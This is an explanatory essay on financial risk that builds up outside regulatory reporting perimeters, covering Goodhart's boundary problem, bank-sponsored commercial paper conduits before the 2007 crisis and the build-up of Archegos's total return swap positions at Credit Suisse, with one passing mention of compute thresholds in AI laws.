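# Risk outside regulatory reporting: shadow banks, family offices, Archegos and AI thresholds

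## How risk comes to sit outside reporting rules

Financial regulators learn about risk mainly from reports. Banks file balance sheets, large investors disclose shareholdings, and dealers send records of derivatives trades to central databases. Each rule requires reports, to a regulator or to the public, on only a stated set of firms, instruments and activities, called its reporting perimeter. Risk that builds up outside the perimeter can still reach the firms inside it, because they lend to and trade with firms outside.

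The main recent case is Archegos Capital Management, a family office, which is a firm that manages one family's wealth and takes no outside investors. Its default in March 2021 cost banks more than $10 billion. Lawmakers have since written cutoffs into some artificial intelligence laws as well, with duties that begin at a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

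### Nonbanks and leverage

Shadow banking is lending and other bank-like activity by firms outside bank regulation. "Nonbank" is the neutral word for such a firm, though people use both terms loosely. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, counted $256.8 trillion of nonbank assets at the end of 2024, or 51 percent of the world's financial assets. That total includes pension funds and insurance companies. The Board's "narrow measure", $76.3 trillion, covers the part that may be open to bank-like trouble, for instance because it relies on short-term funding that investors can suddenly withdraw. Bloomberg's *Shadow Banks Cross $250 Trillion Mark As Watchdog Warns on Data* (2025) applied the label "shadow banks" to the larger figure. Neither number measures what lies outside reporting rules, since many nonbanks, including insurers,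 have their own supervisors.

Lawmakers may leave a rich investor's family office alone because most of the usual reasons for regulating finance don't apply to it. Charles Goodhart (2011), in *The Emerging New Architecture of Financial Regulation*, gives three standard grounds for intervention: monopoly, the protection of customers who know less than the seller, and costs that fall on third parties. A family office has no outside customers to protect, and few are anywhere near a monopoly. It can still impose costs on third parties, but that risk depends largely on its leverage.

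Leverage is exposure to an asset's gains and losses beyond the investor's own capital, usually stated as a multiple of that capital. An investor who puts up $10 million, borrows $40 million and buys $50 million of shares has leverage of five. A 20 percent fall in the share price wipes out the investor's $10 million, and the lender bears the losses from any further fall. Goodhart believes any leveraged intermediary can amplify a credit cycle, whatever its legal form, and he thought the reforms after 2008 focused too narrowly on banks.

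### Where a perimeter can run

Many reporting rules apply to a particular type of firm. A finance company can make the same loans as a bank, without taking deposits, and stay outside a rule for banks. Other rules apply to particular instruments. A rule that requires investors to disclose the shares they own may not cover a contract that pays them the gains on those shares. Rules can also be based on size, which is attractive because it is easy to measure. Goodhart expected, with regret, that regulators would identify "systemically important" firms by size alone, since economists had no agreed way to measure systemic importance.

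Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, describe two porous boundaries in finance. One is between regulated and less regulated firms, and the other is between countries. Allen and Lastra (2018), in *Border Problems II*, treat the second as a case of the first, because a firm supervised in one country is unregulated from another country's point of view. They mention press reports of a Frankfurt company that planned to base savings plans in another European country and sell them to Germans.

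### Goodhart's boundary problem

The standard account of why business collects outside a regulatory perimeter comes from Goodhart's *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008). He set out the argument at greater length in an appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a 2009 report he co-wrote.

An effective rule stops firms from doing something they would have chosen to do, which often costs them money. If loans earn 6 percent and borrowed money costs 5 percent, a bank that must fund $100 of loans with $10 of its own capital makes $1.50 a year, a return of 15 percent on that capital. If a firm outside the rule funds the same loans with only $5 of its own, it makes $1.25, a return of 25 percent. The outside firm is more fragile, but this does not show in good years.

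Investors and borrowers therefore move to the outside firms, and regulated firms respond by opening affiliates outside the boundary. In a crisis, creditors pull their money from the unprotected firms first and place it with the protected ones. The firms that lose funding then have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. Goodhart thought that such a boundary "almost guarantees a cycle of flows into the unregulated part of the system" during expansions, with sudden reversals when trouble comes. He allowed for exceptions, since some rules raise profits by making customers more confident or by keeping competitors out.

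Goodhart draws his evidence from historical cases, the most recent being the network of off-balance-sheet companies that commercial banks had set up before 2007. An older case is the British fringe bank crisis of 1973–74, in which lightly regulated lenders financed much of the property market with wholesale money and collapsed along with it. The Bank of England organised a rescue of the better ones, and Parliament then extended regulation to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979. Goodhart concedes that the constraints that had pushed property lending to the fringe banks were "only partially regulatory", which makes the case weaker support for his argument.

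His account of Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, shows the mechanism more clearly. The agreement sorted loans into very broad risk classes, so banks had to hold more capital against good loans to private borrowers than they would have chosen to. This gave them a reason to sell those loans, sometimes to their own shadow banks, and keep the worse ones.

He also uses the argument against "narrow banking", the proposal to confine official protection to banks that hold only safe, liquid assets. Such banks could not pay competitive interest, so depositors would leave them for less restricted banks in normal times and rush back in a panic. Goodhart acknowledges that his favourite reform, capital requirements that rise in booms, has the same weakness.

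Goodhart's main proposal is that regulators list the markets a country cannot do without, identify the institutions whose failure would disrupt them, and give each a choice between shrinking and accepting regulation. He expects most to shrink and welcomes this, because a small fund can fail without a rescue, though he notes in a footnote that activity clusters just below any size ceiling. He rejects regulating every financial firm or regulating none. He also doubts that legally separating banks from unregulated funds would work, since foreign banks could lend to the funds, or the funds could jointly set up their own lender.

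Small firms that are not dangerous individually can be dangerous together if many hold the same position and all sell at once. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* proposes that such firms, "except for the tinies", should file reports and face some limits if they combine high leverage and short-term debt with assets that are hard to sell in a crisis. The group that wrote it could not agree on whether to regulate them further.

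Goodhart's other proposals are meant to reduce firms' incentive to leave the regulated sector. He wanted rules to constrain firms mainly during booms, using triggers that the authorities announce in advance, so that the average burden of staying regulated is low. He also wanted the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms drawn where customers cannot easily switch, so he proposed that hedge funds require large minimum investments or lock in investors' money for a time.

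He was content to accept some leakage. Foreign banks financed much of Canary Wharf, the London office development, and he recalls that British regulators were relieved. That was a reasonable reaction for a national regulator, though the foreign banks' supervisors presumably saw it differently.

### What the American data show

Goodhart cites cases that fit his argument. A broader test needs a measure of how much activity sits on each side of the regulatory line over time. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022), by Federal Reserve staff, provides one for the United States. It uses quarterly national data on financial assets from 1980 to the third quarter of 2020 and sorts types of institution by their prudential regulator, meaning one that oversees a firm's own soundness rather than its treatment of consumers.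 The three groups are institutions overseen by a federal banking agency, those overseen by another prudential regulator, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission or a state insurance office, and those with no prudential regulator. The paper then calculates the share of all financial-sector assets held by the last group.

That unregulated share stayed near 35 percent from 1980 until the late 1990s and then fell to about 25 percent. (In the original paper, "perimeter" sometimes means the regulated share and sometimes the unregulated one.) The financial sector grew from just under 200 percent of GDP in 1980 to almost 500 percent in 2008, and most of the growth was at regulated institutions, which were mostly not banks. Banks' share of regulated assets fell from about two-thirds in the early 1980s to about one-third by the early 2000s, while the share held by mutual funds, money market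 funds and broker-dealers rose from around 10 percent to nearly 40 percent just before the crisis.

Over the long run, then, finance in the United States has moved into the regulated sector. Goodhart's claim was about booms and busts, so this trend is a problem only for those who read him as saying that finance steadily escapes its regulators. To study booms and busts, Arseneau and colleagues removed the long-run trend from the unregulated share and from the ratio of credit to GDP, and compared what was left.

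| Period | Correlation between credit and the unregulated share | What happened as credit boomed |
|---|---|---|
| First twenty years of the data | −0.67 | Regulated institutions gained ground |
| Last twenty years of the data | 0.40 | Unregulated institutions gained ground |

Only the later period fits Goodhart's prediction. Two credit cycles in forty years are limited evidence, and the paper makes no causal claim. It finds a possible instance of the rush to safety in the first half of 2020, when assets at regulated institutions rose from $75.4 trillion to $79.1 trillion while those at unregulated ones stayed roughly flat at $28.2 trillion.

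The unregulated share depends a good deal on how institutions are classified. The paper counts pension funds as unregulated, although few people would call them shadow banks. The consultancy FedFin (2022) called the comparisons among regulated institutions "idiosyncratic", partly because many securities firms belong to bank holding companies and so have more than one regulator. From late 2017 the paper counts issuers of asset-backed securities as regulated, because a new rule had begun to apply to them, and this change may explain some of the recent fall in the unregulated share. The most serious gap is that the source data do not report hedge funds and private equity firms separately. The paper cites estimates that these firms hold assets worth about 12 percent of GDP, and acknowledges that the omission probably makes regulators' reach look wider than it is.

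### Restricting and reporting

The Federal Reserve staff measured prudential oversight, which involves much more than reporting. Some rules restrict what a firm may hold or how much it may borrow, while a rule that only requires reporting lets the firm take any position as long as someone discloses it. Allen and Lastra similarly distinguish a licence, which permits something the law otherwise forbids and carries continuing conditions, from registration, which only gives access to a market. Reporting is often a condition of a licence, so in practice restrictions and reporting requirements may start to apply to a firm at the same regulatory boundary.

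Goodhart's argument and his cases concern restriction. A duty to report does not cap anyone's leverage, so it would probably drive away less business, but it can still drive away some. Reports cost money to prepare, and since much of that cost is fixed, the burden is heaviest for smaller firms. A fund that is slowly building a large position also does not want rivals to see it and push up the price, though this is a far stronger objection to public disclosure than to a confidential filing. And a firm may fear that a regulator who can see a risk will be better placed to limit it. Goodhart describes regulators following each loophole with a further rule, and a firm that expects this has a reason to avoid reporting from the start.

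How strong these motives are is an empirical question, and it will differ between a one-page annual form and a daily list of positions.

### Avoidance, other growth and unread reports

Risk sometimes sits outside the perimeter because someone moved it there, though commentators tend to assume this whenever a loss appears there. Avoidance means that a firm changes its legal form, location, size or choice of contract because of a rule, as when banks sold good loans in response to Basel I. The best evidence of avoidance is that behaviour changes after the rule does. Arseneau and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, which found that lending leaked out of the regulated system after British requirements changed.

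Activity outside the perimeter can also grow for reasons unrelated to regulation. Nonbank assets rose 9.4 percent in 2024, double the 4.7 percent growth of banks, and the Financial Stability Board attributed this to investors' appetite for risk, rising asset prices and lower interest rates. When share prices rise, an investment fund that holds shares grows even if nobody moves money into it. Over a longer period, regulation probably did contribute. According to GlobalCapital's *If it looks like a bank, acts like a bank*, Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, thinks nonbanks have gained on banks since 2008 partly because they are less regulated. Both explanations can be true, and growth figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

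Either way, the regulator lacks the same information. The Board found severe gaps in official data on private credit (direct lending to companies by funds and other nonbanks), so national authorities had to rely on proxies and market intelligence.

The remaining possibility is that the information was inside the regulatory perimeter, but nobody examined it or compared one firm's report with another's. Goodhart came close to this criticism in discussing 2006 and 2007, when supervisors often did not fully understand the chains of affiliates set up by the banks they supervised. He thought the supervisors should not have been surprised.

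A single episode can involve avoidance, ordinary growth and unread reports, and each needs a different remedy. A regulator can counter avoidance by writing the rule around the economic substance of a position, or by lowering the cost of staying inside the perimeter. Ordinary growth calls for reviewing the perimeter every few years as markets change. If nobody reads the existing reports, widening the perimeter only produces more unread ones.

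## Bank-sponsored conduits before the 2007 crisis

The off-balance-sheet companies in Goodhart's account included asset-backed commercial paper conduits. A conduit is a legally separate company, set up by a bank, that buys long-term assets with short-term borrowing. By July 2007, conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper (short-term debt sold to investors) outstanding in the US market, compared with about $940 billion of Treasury bills. Banks held little or no capital against the conduits' assets but carried most of the risk, because they had promised to repay the conduits' investors.

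### From the sponsor bank to the investor

The bank that set up a conduit, called its sponsor, chose what the conduit bought. Some conduits bought loans and unpaid invoices from the bank's business customers. Others bought securities that other institutions had made by pooling mortgages or other loans. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013), the main study of the market, reports that these assets typically took three to five years to mature. The conduit funded them by selling commercial paper that usually fell due in 30 days or less, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which may hold only highly rated debt.

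Almost every sponsor guaranteed its conduit's commercial paper. If investors stopped buying the paper, the bank had to provide the money and take the assets at full price, whatever they were then worth. In return, it charged a fee or kept the conduit's profit.

Acharya and Schnabl (2010) report in *Do Global Banks Spread Global Imbalances?* that Ormond Quay, a conduit run by the German regional bank Sachsen Landesbank, held $11.4 billion of securities in July 2007, more than half of them backed by home mortgages. All the securities had an AAA rating from at least one agency. The conduit's equity was about $36 million, or 0.3 percent of its assets. The rating agency Moody's gave the conduit's commercial paper its top short-term rating and stated in its report that the rating depended on the bank's guarantees.

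Guarantees varied in strength. A credit guarantee required the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, while a liquidity guarantee required it to repay them only if the assets were not in default. Some conduits issued extendible notes, which let them delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, and so gave the assets more time to default before repayment was due. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also sold longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed.

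Under a liquidity guarantee, investors formally bore the risk of default, but banks defined default so narrowly that investors would almost always be repaid before it was declared. Assets usually counted as in default only once a rating agency had cut them below investment grade or late payments had passed a set level, and both happened slowly. The paper outstanding had a median maturity of 28 days, so an investor who heard bad news could wait for repayment and leave the bank holding the assets.

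### Capital for the same loan, held two ways

American capital rules, which followed Basel I, required a bank to hold capital equal to 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets. An ordinary corporate loan had a risk weight of 100 percent, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital. If the bank had only promised to lend, it first multiplied the promised amount by a "conversion factor" to get an equivalent loan amount.

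That factor was zero for liquidity lines of one year or less until 2004, when the four federal bank regulators raised it to 10 percent for lines supporting commercial paper (*Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance*, Federal Register, 2004). The table applies the rule to the $100 million loan.

| Where the loan sits | Conversion factor | Capital the bank needs |
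|---|---|---|
| On the bank's own balance sheet | None | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a full credit guarantee | 100% | $8 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity line of more than one year | 50% | $4 million |
| In a conduit with a liquidity line of one year or less, before 30 September 2004 | 0% | $0 |
| The same conduit and line, from 30 September 2004 | 10% | $0.8 million |

Most conduits with liquidity lines also had a credit guarantee for 5 to 10 percent of their assets. If the sponsor guarantees $10 million of a $100 million loan, it needs $0.8 million of capital for that part and $0.72 million for the other $90 million. The total of $1.52 million is still 81 percent less than it would need for the same loan on its own balance sheet.

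For AAA-rated securities, which had a risk weight of 20 percent, the saving was the same in percentage terms but smaller in dollars. A bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of these securities on its balance sheet, but only $160,000 if a conduit held them and the bank provided a short-term liquidity line.

### How the low charge survived Enron

Regulators had a chance to close this gap after the energy company Enron failed in late 2001. Enron had hidden debts in off-balance-sheet companies built much like conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, responded in 2003 with a rule called FIN 46. A company that held most of such an entity's risks or rewards now had to consolidate it, which means putting the entity's assets and debts on the company's own balance sheet.

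Consolidating the conduits would have increased sponsors' capital requirements. In October 2003 the bank regulators temporarily let sponsors exclude conduit assets from their risk-weighted assets, and in July 2004 the Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced that the exclusion would be permanent. The regulators reasoned that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure" to conduits. Yet they explained in the same document that a liquidity line exposes a bank to credit risk, since the bank may have to buy assets at the first sign of trouble.

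The regulators had proposed a conversion factor of 20 percent. Of the 13 organisations that commented, seven called this too high, and one warned that it would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. The regulators settled on 10 percent, which they thought closer to the capital that banks set aside internally for such lines. They also barred the lines from funding assets 90 or more days overdue, or rated securities that had fallen below investment grade. These limits gave little protection to a bank whose investors could leave within weeks.

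Banks also had to meet a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, and regulators refused to exempt consolidated conduits from it. Banks avoided consolidation by selling "expected loss notes". The accounting test for consolidation was based on expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. Past default rates were so low that the expected loss was almost zero. If an outside investor bought a note that absorbed it, the sponsor no longer had to consolidate the conduit, even though the bank still bore any larger loss. An industry group later estimated that such notes amounted to 0.1 percent of conduit assets.

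Bens and Monahan, cited by Acharya and colleagues, found that 13 banks reported such restructurings, including almost every American bank with a significant conduit business. The restructurings were avoidance, since the banks' business went on as before. Citibank ended up with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet. By 2004 Bank of America administered $45.4 billion of conduits off its balance sheet and $7.7 billion on it.

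### Did the capital rule drive the growth?

Banks kept conduits off their balance sheets by restructuring them, but this doesn't show that low capital requirements were the reason banks had so many. To test whether they were, Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on all 938 conduits that the agency rated between 2001 and 2009. They matched the sponsors to the accounts of 126 large American and European banks for 2000 to 2006.

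Conduits' outstanding commercial paper stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing rapidly again in late 2004, after the regulators' decision. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from about $500 billion in September 2004 to about $900 billion in July 2007. The timing alone is weak evidence that regulation caused these changes, since mortgage lending was booming in the same years. Mortgage lenders and structured finance firms, which faced looser capital rules or none, did not increase their use of liquidity guarantees after 2004, which is better evidence.

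Acharya and colleagues then test whether banks short of capital used conduits more. They measure capital as equity divided by total assets, because conduits helped banks keep their regulatory capital ratios up, which makes those ratios a poor guide. When a bank's equity share was one standard deviation higher, its liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by about 10 percent of its equity, compared with an average of 25 percent of equity. The regulatory ratio had no statistically significant relation to conduit use.

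Part of this result could be mechanical. The study measures conduit use relative to equity, so a fall in equity raises the measure even if the conduit stays the same size. The same calculation for credit guarantees, which saved no capital, should show this effect too, but it shows no significant relation. However, credit-guaranteed paper averaged only 1.8 percent of equity and the estimates are imprecise, so this check is less reassuring than the study suggests. The choice of guarantee is stronger evidence. In January 2007, about 61 percent of all conduit paper had the liquidity guarantee, which saved capital, and only 13 percent had the credit guarantee, which gave investors almost the same protection.

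### The run of August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value the mortgage securities they held. Within a day the interest rate on overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight. Investors stopped renewing their paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

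Investors were more willing to stay where the guarantee was strong. Acharya and colleagues used records of 777,758 sales of commercial paper by 349 conduits to compare the four months before 9 August with the four months after. Their estimates imply that the average conduit with a liquidity guarantee had about 19 percent less paper outstanding after the run began. The fall was about 60 percent for extendible notes and SIVs. Conduits with credit guarantees fared as well as those with liquidity guarantees, so investors evidently regarded the two as much the same.

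They were right to, as the record of defaults to the end of 2008 shows.

| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share that defaulted by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Of the conduits' commercial paper, 97.5 percent was repaid or still being honoured. Nobody published the losses on the underlying assets, so Acharya and colleagues assume a loss rate of 5 or 15 percent. At 5 percent, sponsors would have lost $68 billion and outside investors about $2 billion. At 15 percent, sponsors would have lost $204 billion and outside investors about $5 billion. The totals depend on the assumed rates, but the split between banks and investors is based on the default record.

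In the three days around 9 August, share prices also fell about 1.1 percentage points more at a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity, as Citibank's roughly did, than at an otherwise similar bank with no conduits.

Sachsen Landesbank had $12.5 billion of conduit paper and $1.3 billion of core capital at the start of 2007, so a loss of little more than 10 percent on the assets would have wiped out that capital. The bank could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August. IKB, another German bank with a large conduit, also had to be bailed out. Larger sponsors survived but had to find cash quickly. Acharya, Afonso and Kovner report in *How Do Global Banks Scramble for Liquidity?* that American banks raised deposits and borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored lending system. Foreign banks had less access to either source, so they lent less to other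 banks overnight and borrowed more from the Federal Reserve.

### What supervisors and investors could see

Much of this was public. American banks described their conduits in annual filings, including those they kept off their balance sheets. Moody's reports named each conduit's sponsor and described its assets and guarantees. In a 2003 guide to the market, Moody's explained that a sponsor could finance its customers this way without "holding incremental regulatory capital".

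A bank's main accounts showed little about its conduits. Total assets excluded unconsolidated conduits, and their risk barely affected the capital ratio. Few banks reported conduit income separately. Adding up the conduits a bank sponsored could also understate its exposure, because some banks guaranteed other firms' conduits too. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored $68.6 billion of commercial paper in January 2007, but a rating agency put its total guarantees to conduits at $107.5 billion.

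Investors do not seem to have worried about the conduit exposure they could see. From January to July 2007, banks with more exposure had no better or worse share returns than other banks, after allowing for other differences between them. These returns are consistent with investors either missing the guarantees or knowing about them and thinking the assets were safe.

Supervisors had less excuse, because American regulators had described the credit risk in liquidity lines in their own rule, and *In the Shadow of Basel* dates international regulators' concern about such arrangements to 1999. Thiemann blames competition between countries for the inaction. Once the Basel agreement had set a common minimum, national regulators resisted going further because they feared putting their own banks at a disadvantage.

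### Countries with different rules

Under Basel I, British and German banks faced no capital charge on liquidity lines, as had been the case for American banks. Basel II, the revised agreement that European countries were adopting in 2006 and 2007, raised the conversion factor to 20 percent. Many European banks had also moved to international accounting standards, which put conduits on their published balance sheets. Their supervisors still ignored conduits when calculating capital. The banks kept sponsoring them, so disclosure evidently did little to discourage the business while the capital saving remained.

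Spain required the full 8 percent. Its regulator was reportedly worried about a domestic housing boom and didn't want banks adding to their exposure through conduits. Portugal also required full capital. Acharya and Schnabl found no conduits run by Portuguese banks and only one exception in Spain, Santander, which had conduits through its British subsidiary, Abbey National. This fits the capital explanation well, though two countries are a small sample and such strict regulators may have discouraged conduits in other ways.

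Canada introduced a capital charge on banks' liquidity lines to conduits in 2004 but exempted lines that paid out only in a "general market disruption". Most Canadian conduits switched to these lines. Moody's and Standard & Poor's then stopped rating Canadian conduit paper because they thought the new lines were too weak to protect investors, but a Canadian agency continued to rate it. When the market froze in 2007, some banks argued that this was not a general disruption and refused to pay. These banks had passed the risk to investors, including Canadian money market funds, which lost money when the conduits defaulted.

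Formal rules probably do not fully explain why conduit markets differed between countries. In *Stitched on the Edge*, Thiemann and Lepoutre (2017) compare France, Germany and the Netherlands and trace differences between the three markets to how closely regulators took part in professional discussions of what counted as compliance.

### Conduits as a source of funding

The case for conduits is that they financed useful things. In early 2007 the largest group, with $548 billion of paper, bought assets from several sellers, usually customers of the sponsor. Their largest type of asset was trade receivables (money that businesses owe each other for goods), followed by securities, car loans and credit card debt. A smaller group, with $214 billion, mainly bought ready-made securities. A law firm's account by Mohan says that money market funds had a "voracious appetite" for the paper, and that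 regulators were comfortable with the banks' support because it seemed so unlikely to be needed.

Banks also had a reason to give guarantees. The sponsor often knew more about the assets than a money market fund could, and a bank that bears the losses has reason to choose them carefully.

These points explain why conduits existed and why banks stood behind them, but not why a bank should hold a tenth of the usual capital, or none, against the same risk. A sponsor could have served its customers just as well with a credit guarantee, but few chose to. Banks in Spain and Portugal presumably also had customers with invoices to finance.

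Acharya and colleagues also estimate what the capital saving was worth. If shareholders expect to earn 5 percentage points more than lenders, holding 8 percent capital adds 0.4 percent of assets to the annual cost of funding. Deutsche Bank earned €6 million in fees on €6.3 billion of conduit commitments, and Bank of New York Mellon earned $3 million on $3.2 billion, or about 0.1 percent in each case. If the bank had held the full 8 percent, such a conduit would have lost about 0.3 percent a year. Under the 10 percent conversion factor, capital cost only 0.04 percent, which left a small profit.

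Fees from two banks are weak evidence, and they leave out whatever a bank earned from keeping a customer's other business. Some conduits for trade receivables might have survived at higher fees, but those holding other institutions' mortgage securities seem less likely to have done so, since they had few customers to charge.

### Back onto the balance sheet

State Street, an American bank with $21.8 billion of conduit assets, chose to consolidate its conduits in May 2009 and announced an after-tax loss of $3.7 billion. The next month the Financial Accounting Standards Board changed the consolidation rule for all companies with Statement No. 167, which took effect for most banks at the start of 2010. Under the new rule, a company must consolidate an entity if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits. A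 sponsor that ran a conduit and guaranteed its paper generally met both conditions, and could no longer avoid consolidation by selling a note that covered the expected loss.

In January 2010 American bank regulators withdrew the exclusion they had made permanent in 2004 and gave banks the option of a transition period. Conduit assets on a sponsor's balance sheet now counted towards its risk-weighted assets, so the $100 million loan in the example needed $8 million of capital again.

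Thiemann and Tröger (2020), in *The Case for a Normatively Charged Approach to Regulating Shadow Banking*, would turn this into a general method. They want supervisors to ask who bears the "tail risk" (the losses in rare but severe events) of any new arrangement. If a regulated bank bears it, the supervisor should apply the rules that would cover the same risk on the bank's balance sheet. An expected loss note would fail this test because it covers average losses and leaves the severe ones with the bank. Supervisors need to know the terms of the contracts to apply the test, and Thiemann and Tröger propose getting much of that information from the lawyers, auditors and consultants who work on them.

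## Archegos: how the positions were built and why they failed

The banks that financed Archegos Capital Management mostly owned the shares involved, whereas banks that sponsored conduits had guaranteed assets they kept off their balance sheets. Archegos's banks had bought the shares to match contracts under which the firm bore any loss on them, and they held collateral in case it could not pay. When prices fell in March 2021, Archegos ran out of cash, and several banks held far too little collateral.

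The most detailed account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021). The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a special committee of the bank's board, drawing on more than 80 interviews and over 10 million documents and other records. The report covers Credit Suisse's own dealings with Archegos in detail, but its information about other banks' terms comes mostly from what Archegos told Credit Suisse.

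### Prime brokers and total return swaps

A prime broker is the part of a bank that finances, holds and settles positions for hedge funds and similar clients. If a client has $5,000 and wants to buy $25,000 of a company's shares, the prime broker can lend the other $20,000 and keep the shares as collateral.

With a total return swap, the client gets the same gains and losses without owning the shares. The bank pays the client any rise in the value of $25,000 of shares, the client pays the bank any fall, and the client pays a financing charge in both cases. The client still puts up $5,000 as collateral for the swap. Under either arrangement, the client makes $3,000 before interest if the shares rise to $28,000, and loses $3,000 plus interest if they fall to $22,000.

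The bank doesn't want to bet on the share price, so it usually buys $25,000 of the shares when the swap begins. Its gains on the shares then cover what it owes the client on the swap. It can also hedge with an opposite swap if another client wants to bet against the same company. Either hedge leaves the bank with little risk from the share price as long as the client keeps paying. If the client stops, the bank is left with a block of shares and loses money on any further fall in the price.

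Archegos liked swaps partly because it did not have to disclose them, as it would have with large shareholdings. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, points to international capital rules as a reason banks liked them too. Under those rules, an ordinary prime brokerage loan brings leverage and funding charges, whereas a bank can net a swap against the shares it holds as a hedge. The client's exposure is much the same either way, so the bank's saving came from the form of the contract, as it had with conduits.

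### Initial and variation margin

When a client opens a swap, it posts collateral called initial margin, which covers the bank's losses if the client defaults. The two sides also pay each other variation margin as the position's market value changes. If the $25,000 position falls to $20,000, the client owes the bank $5,000, and Credit Suisse would typically ask for it the next morning and expect payment that day. If the position rises to $30,000, the bank owes the client $5,000. The client can take the cash or leave it with the bank as "excess margin", which it can withdraw at any time.

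Variation margin settles price changes daily, so initial margin only has to cover losses between the client's last payment and the bank's sale of the shares. That period might be a day for a small holding in a widely traded company, but it can be weeks for a very large holding, so the bank needs more initial margin for the larger one.

For ordinary prime brokerage loans, Credit Suisse used "dynamic" margining, recalculating the client's initial margin as prices and other risks changed. For swaps with American clients it used "static" margining, which fixed the dollar amount at the start. If a client posted $5,000 on a $25,000 position, its margin was 20 percent, but once the position rose to $30,000, the same $5,000 was only 16.7 percent. Under dynamic margining, the bank would have kept $1,000 of the client's $5,000 gain to restore the margin to 20 percent.

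The difference was largely an unintended result of company structure and software. American rules required Credit Suisse to keep these clients' ordinary holdings in a US subsidiary. That subsidiary did not trade such swaps, so the bank recorded them in a British one, and its systems could not calculate a combined margin for the two. Staff could have recalculated the swap margin by hand every day, as they did for one or two clients that asked.

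Many swaps correct the problem by resetting, often every month. The two sides settle the gain or loss and start again at the current price, with new initial margin. Archegos preferred "bullet" swaps, which run for more than a year without a reset, and its own typically ran for 24 months. Some clients wanted bullet swaps because they believed that a reset could trigger tax and that a longer contract would qualify for the lower tax rate on long-term gains. Credit Suisse added 0.05 percentage points to the financing charge for bullet swaps, an increase its employees later acknowledged was insignificant given the risk.

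### The margin cut of 2019

Archegos grew out of Tiger Asia, a hedge fund run by Bill Hwang. In 2012 the firm pleaded guilty to wire fraud in an insider trading case. It then returned its outside investors' money and became a family office with about $500 million. Its capital had grown to $3.9 billion by 2016, but Archegos lost 36 percent in 2018, and Credit Suisse recorded its capital at $2.65 billion in late 2019.

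Until 2019 Archegos posted initial margin of 15 to 25 percent, averaging about 20 percent, on its swaps at Credit Suisse. Most of these swaps were short positions, which gain when a share price falls. Archegos held its long positions, which gain when prices rise, mainly as ordinary shares financed by the bank. In May 2019 it asked for lower swap margins, arguing that the shorts offset the longs and that another prime broker required less margin and calculated it on the two together.

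Credit Suisse cut the standard margin rate to 7.5 percent. It applied the new rate to existing swaps as well as new ones, so it had to return margin to Archegos.

The decision was defensible for the portfolio Archegos had at the time. The bank's analysts calculated that the remaining margin on swaps and shares together was almost three times what the bank stood to lose in a severe market fall. Archegos also agreed to post 5 percentage points more margin on any part of a position above two days' average trading volume in the stock, and a further 8.5 points on any part above five days'. But these conditions appeared only in emails, not in a formal contract, and Credit Suisse found no sign that its staff ever applied them, although many positions later passed the limits. The bank also did not raise the margin rate again when the short positions that had justified the lower rate disappeared.

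Archegos responded to the cheaper terms by using more swaps. By September 2019 its swap portfolio at the bank was twice the size of its ordinary holdings there.

### A larger and more one-sided portfolio

On 7 February 2020, long positions made up 51 percent of Archegos's portfolio at Credit Suisse. By 6 March the figure was 72 percent, and in nearly every later week it was between 63 and 95 percent. Archegos had begun to open its long positions as swaps, with margin of 7.5 percent, instead of buying the shares through the prime broker with margin of at least 15 percent.

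By 1 September 2020 its gross exposure at the bank (the value of all long and short positions added together) was $9.45 billion, with $7.18 billion long and $2.27 billion short. About three-quarters of the total was in swaps. The average initial margin on the swaps had fallen to 5.9 percent, below even the new standard rate, because rising prices had eroded the margin on older swaps and the bank had accepted 4 or 5 percent on some short positions that helped to hedge its own book.

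Credit Suisse asked Archegos to balance its portfolio with more bets against broad share indexes, and Archegos placed them with the bank and elsewhere. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, put Archegos's short swaps on broad funds and baskets of shares at tens of billions of dollars. These shorts protect an investor against a general fall in the market, because they gain roughly what the long positions lose, but they offer almost no protection when a few companies' shares fall on their own.

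Archegos had bet on only a few companies. In December 2020 it told Credit Suisse that its five largest long positions equalled 175 percent of its capital. The bank's next credit review listed swaps of $1.7 billion on the media company ViacomCBS, $1.5 billion on Baidu and $1.2 billion on Tencent. Archegos now estimated that it would need two weeks to a month to sell its whole portfolio, up from a few days in earlier years.

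Even that assumed an orderly sale by Archegos itself. Archegos held much the same positions through its other prime brokers, and Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals* reports at least ten swap counterparties, each with little or no view of Archegos's swaps with the others.

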